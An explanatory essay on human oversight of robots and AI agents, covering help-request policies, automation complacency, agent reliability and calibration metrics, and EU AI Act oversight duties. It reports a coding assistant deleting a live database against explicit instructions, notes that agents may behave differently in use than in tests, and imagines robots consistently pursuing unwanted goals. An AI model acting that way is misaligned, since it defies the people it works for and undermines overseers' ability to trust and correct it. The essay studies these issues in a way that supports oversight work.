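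These figures probably understate people's ability. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often did a task differently from the reference policy, such as by grasping an object from the other side. Participants also controlled the arm using a joystick-like device and two camera views. Still, even experienced people did not reliably improve the outcome by taking over. Stopping a machine takes less skill than steering it, so oversight is easier where the machine has a safe way to stop.

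### When the robot asks for help

A robot that asks for help does part of the third step for its supervisor. The usual method is a fixed rule, such as raising an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained an alert policy by reinforcement learning on recorded missions. The policy's network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The policy mostly asks for help when the robot is predicted to make little progress alone, and asks more often when help is predicted to achieve a lot.

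Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. They could place waypoints to guide the robot, and at the same time they had to check objects it had detected.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
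| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, people explored more and reported less workload than in either of the other conditions, but their trust in the robot didn't differ significantly. Participants said that dividing their attention was difficult and that alerts were most useful when they were busy checking objects. When they decided for themselves whether to intervene, they relied on whether the robot slowed down, stopped or returned to places it had already explored. Progress was also important in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study.

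More than a third of the learned alerts still didn't lead to a successful intervention. The method also defines success as exploring more area, so it could not alert a supervisor to a robot that explores efficiently where it shouldn't be. Supervisors who rely on requests for help therefore need the robot's measure of success to be right.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Human-factors research has found that people watch reliable automation less closely. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant in some sessions and alternated between high and low every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing the faults it missed than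 people with the alternating system. When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed the missed faults well in both conditions.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that such complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed, especially when it went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as a learned control policy does.

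These studies concern how reliable automation is, not how regularly it moves. The 1993 experiment varied how consistently the automation caught faults, and a policy can be very reliable while moving irregularly. People may also pay less attention to a machine when they expect its every movement, but testing this would require policies that fail equally often and differ only in how regularly they move.

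The detection example gives a rough idea of how much inattention would matter. If people were as sensitive as the monitor at its first setting, someone who watched the steadiest machine in the table a tenth of the time would catch about as many faulty readings as someone who watched the most erratic one constantly. So regular behaviour could more than make up for some inattention if the fault lasts. But if the fault causes a crash within two seconds, a person who looks up every twenty seconds will usually be too late.

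Alarms can bring a person's attention back, but people may miss alarms that come close together or stop responding after many false ones, according to research cited by Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*. They are developing a display for supervising four delivery drones, with eight readings for each. A program learns which of the 32 readings to highlight. It receives a penalty when the user's understanding of the drones is out of date and another for every highlight, so it should highlight only what the user doesn't already know.

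In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous winds just as its rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor, and removed the highlight once the simulated user had looked at both readings. In other cases, the program failed to highlight something important. Klößner and colleagues have so far tested it only with a model of where people look, and plan to test it with real users.

### Agents built on language models

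Many language models that act as agents, such as by editing files or issuing refunds, are also partly trained with reinforcement learning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of such agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It uses "predictability" to mean that an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, and it counts how regular the agent's behavior is under consistency.

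The consistency of outcomes is measured by running each task five times. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs, the score is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Two other measures compare which actions the agent takes across runs and in what order.

Predictability has three measures, all based on the confidence that an agent reports after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether, for example, tasks with a stated confidence of 80 per cent succeed 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one. The third measure, 1 minus the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

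The difference between calibration and discrimination matters for oversight. Suppose two agents each succeed at 70 per cent of tasks. The first always reports a confidence of 70 per cent, so it is calibrated, but its reports don't help an overseer tell its successes from its failures. The second reports 100 per cent when it has succeeded and 40 per cent when it has failed, which separates the two even though the 40 per cent is too high.

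| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 (chance) | 1.00 |
| 1 minus Brier score | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a supervisor choose which results to check. The second is less well calibrated, but a supervisor could find all its failures by checking only the results with a confidence below 50 per cent.

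Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

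Outcomes remained inconsistent even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Many agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

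These measures share a weakness with Zhou and colleagues' definition of predictability. An agent that fails at everything and reports zero confidence gets a perfect score for both consistency of outcomes and predictability. The agent also rates its confidence only after it has finished, which is early enough for someone to check a report but too late to prevent a wrong refund. An agent may also behave differently in use than in tests, as when a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

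Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act on their own. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use, understand their capacities and limitations, and detect unexpected performance. *Article 14 human oversight*, a copy of the legal text, also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button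 or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The Act doesn't require regular behaviour as such. But nobody can detect unexpected performance without knowing what to expect, so a developer whose system behaves erratically may find this duty harder to meet. The duty to provide a safe stop is demanding for machines that move. A robot arm can usually freeze in place, but a two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power, and a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers others.

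Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so the duty to enable awareness of it may change little. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law makes developers responsible for enabling this awareness but doesn't adequately address the system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias. For example, an overseer who knows about automation bias may still miss a fault because they have four other screens to watch.

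None of these duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties by 16 months without changing them, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law.

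The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, but Arthur Holland Michel discusses them in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The report distinguishes predictability (how well people can anticipate a system's actions and their effects) from understandability (how well people can make sense of how it works). A commander may be able to anticipate a drone's manoeuvres in tests but not its effects in battle, where the enemy adapts and conditions differ from those in training. The report's advice to governments isn't binding.

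### Harm that everyone can foresee

Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't want. This applies to physical robots too. Suppose a company's delivery robots take a short cut past a school at full speed every morning. Their training penalised late parcels and collisions, but the children avoid collisions by jumping out of the way. Parents can predict almost to the minute when the robots will come. A consistency check finds no problem because the robots do the same thing every day, and a remote supervisor sees steady progress. A program that forecasts whether each parcel will arrive on time is nearly always right.

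The parents can use what they know to hold their children back, but they can't change the route. The supervisor could stop a robot, but may hesitate if late parcels count against them or if only a manager can order a detour. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task. That rule would help here only if the law classed the robots as high-risk, and even then the company would choose who holds the authority. The parents would still have to persuade that person, or the city, to make the robots slow down.
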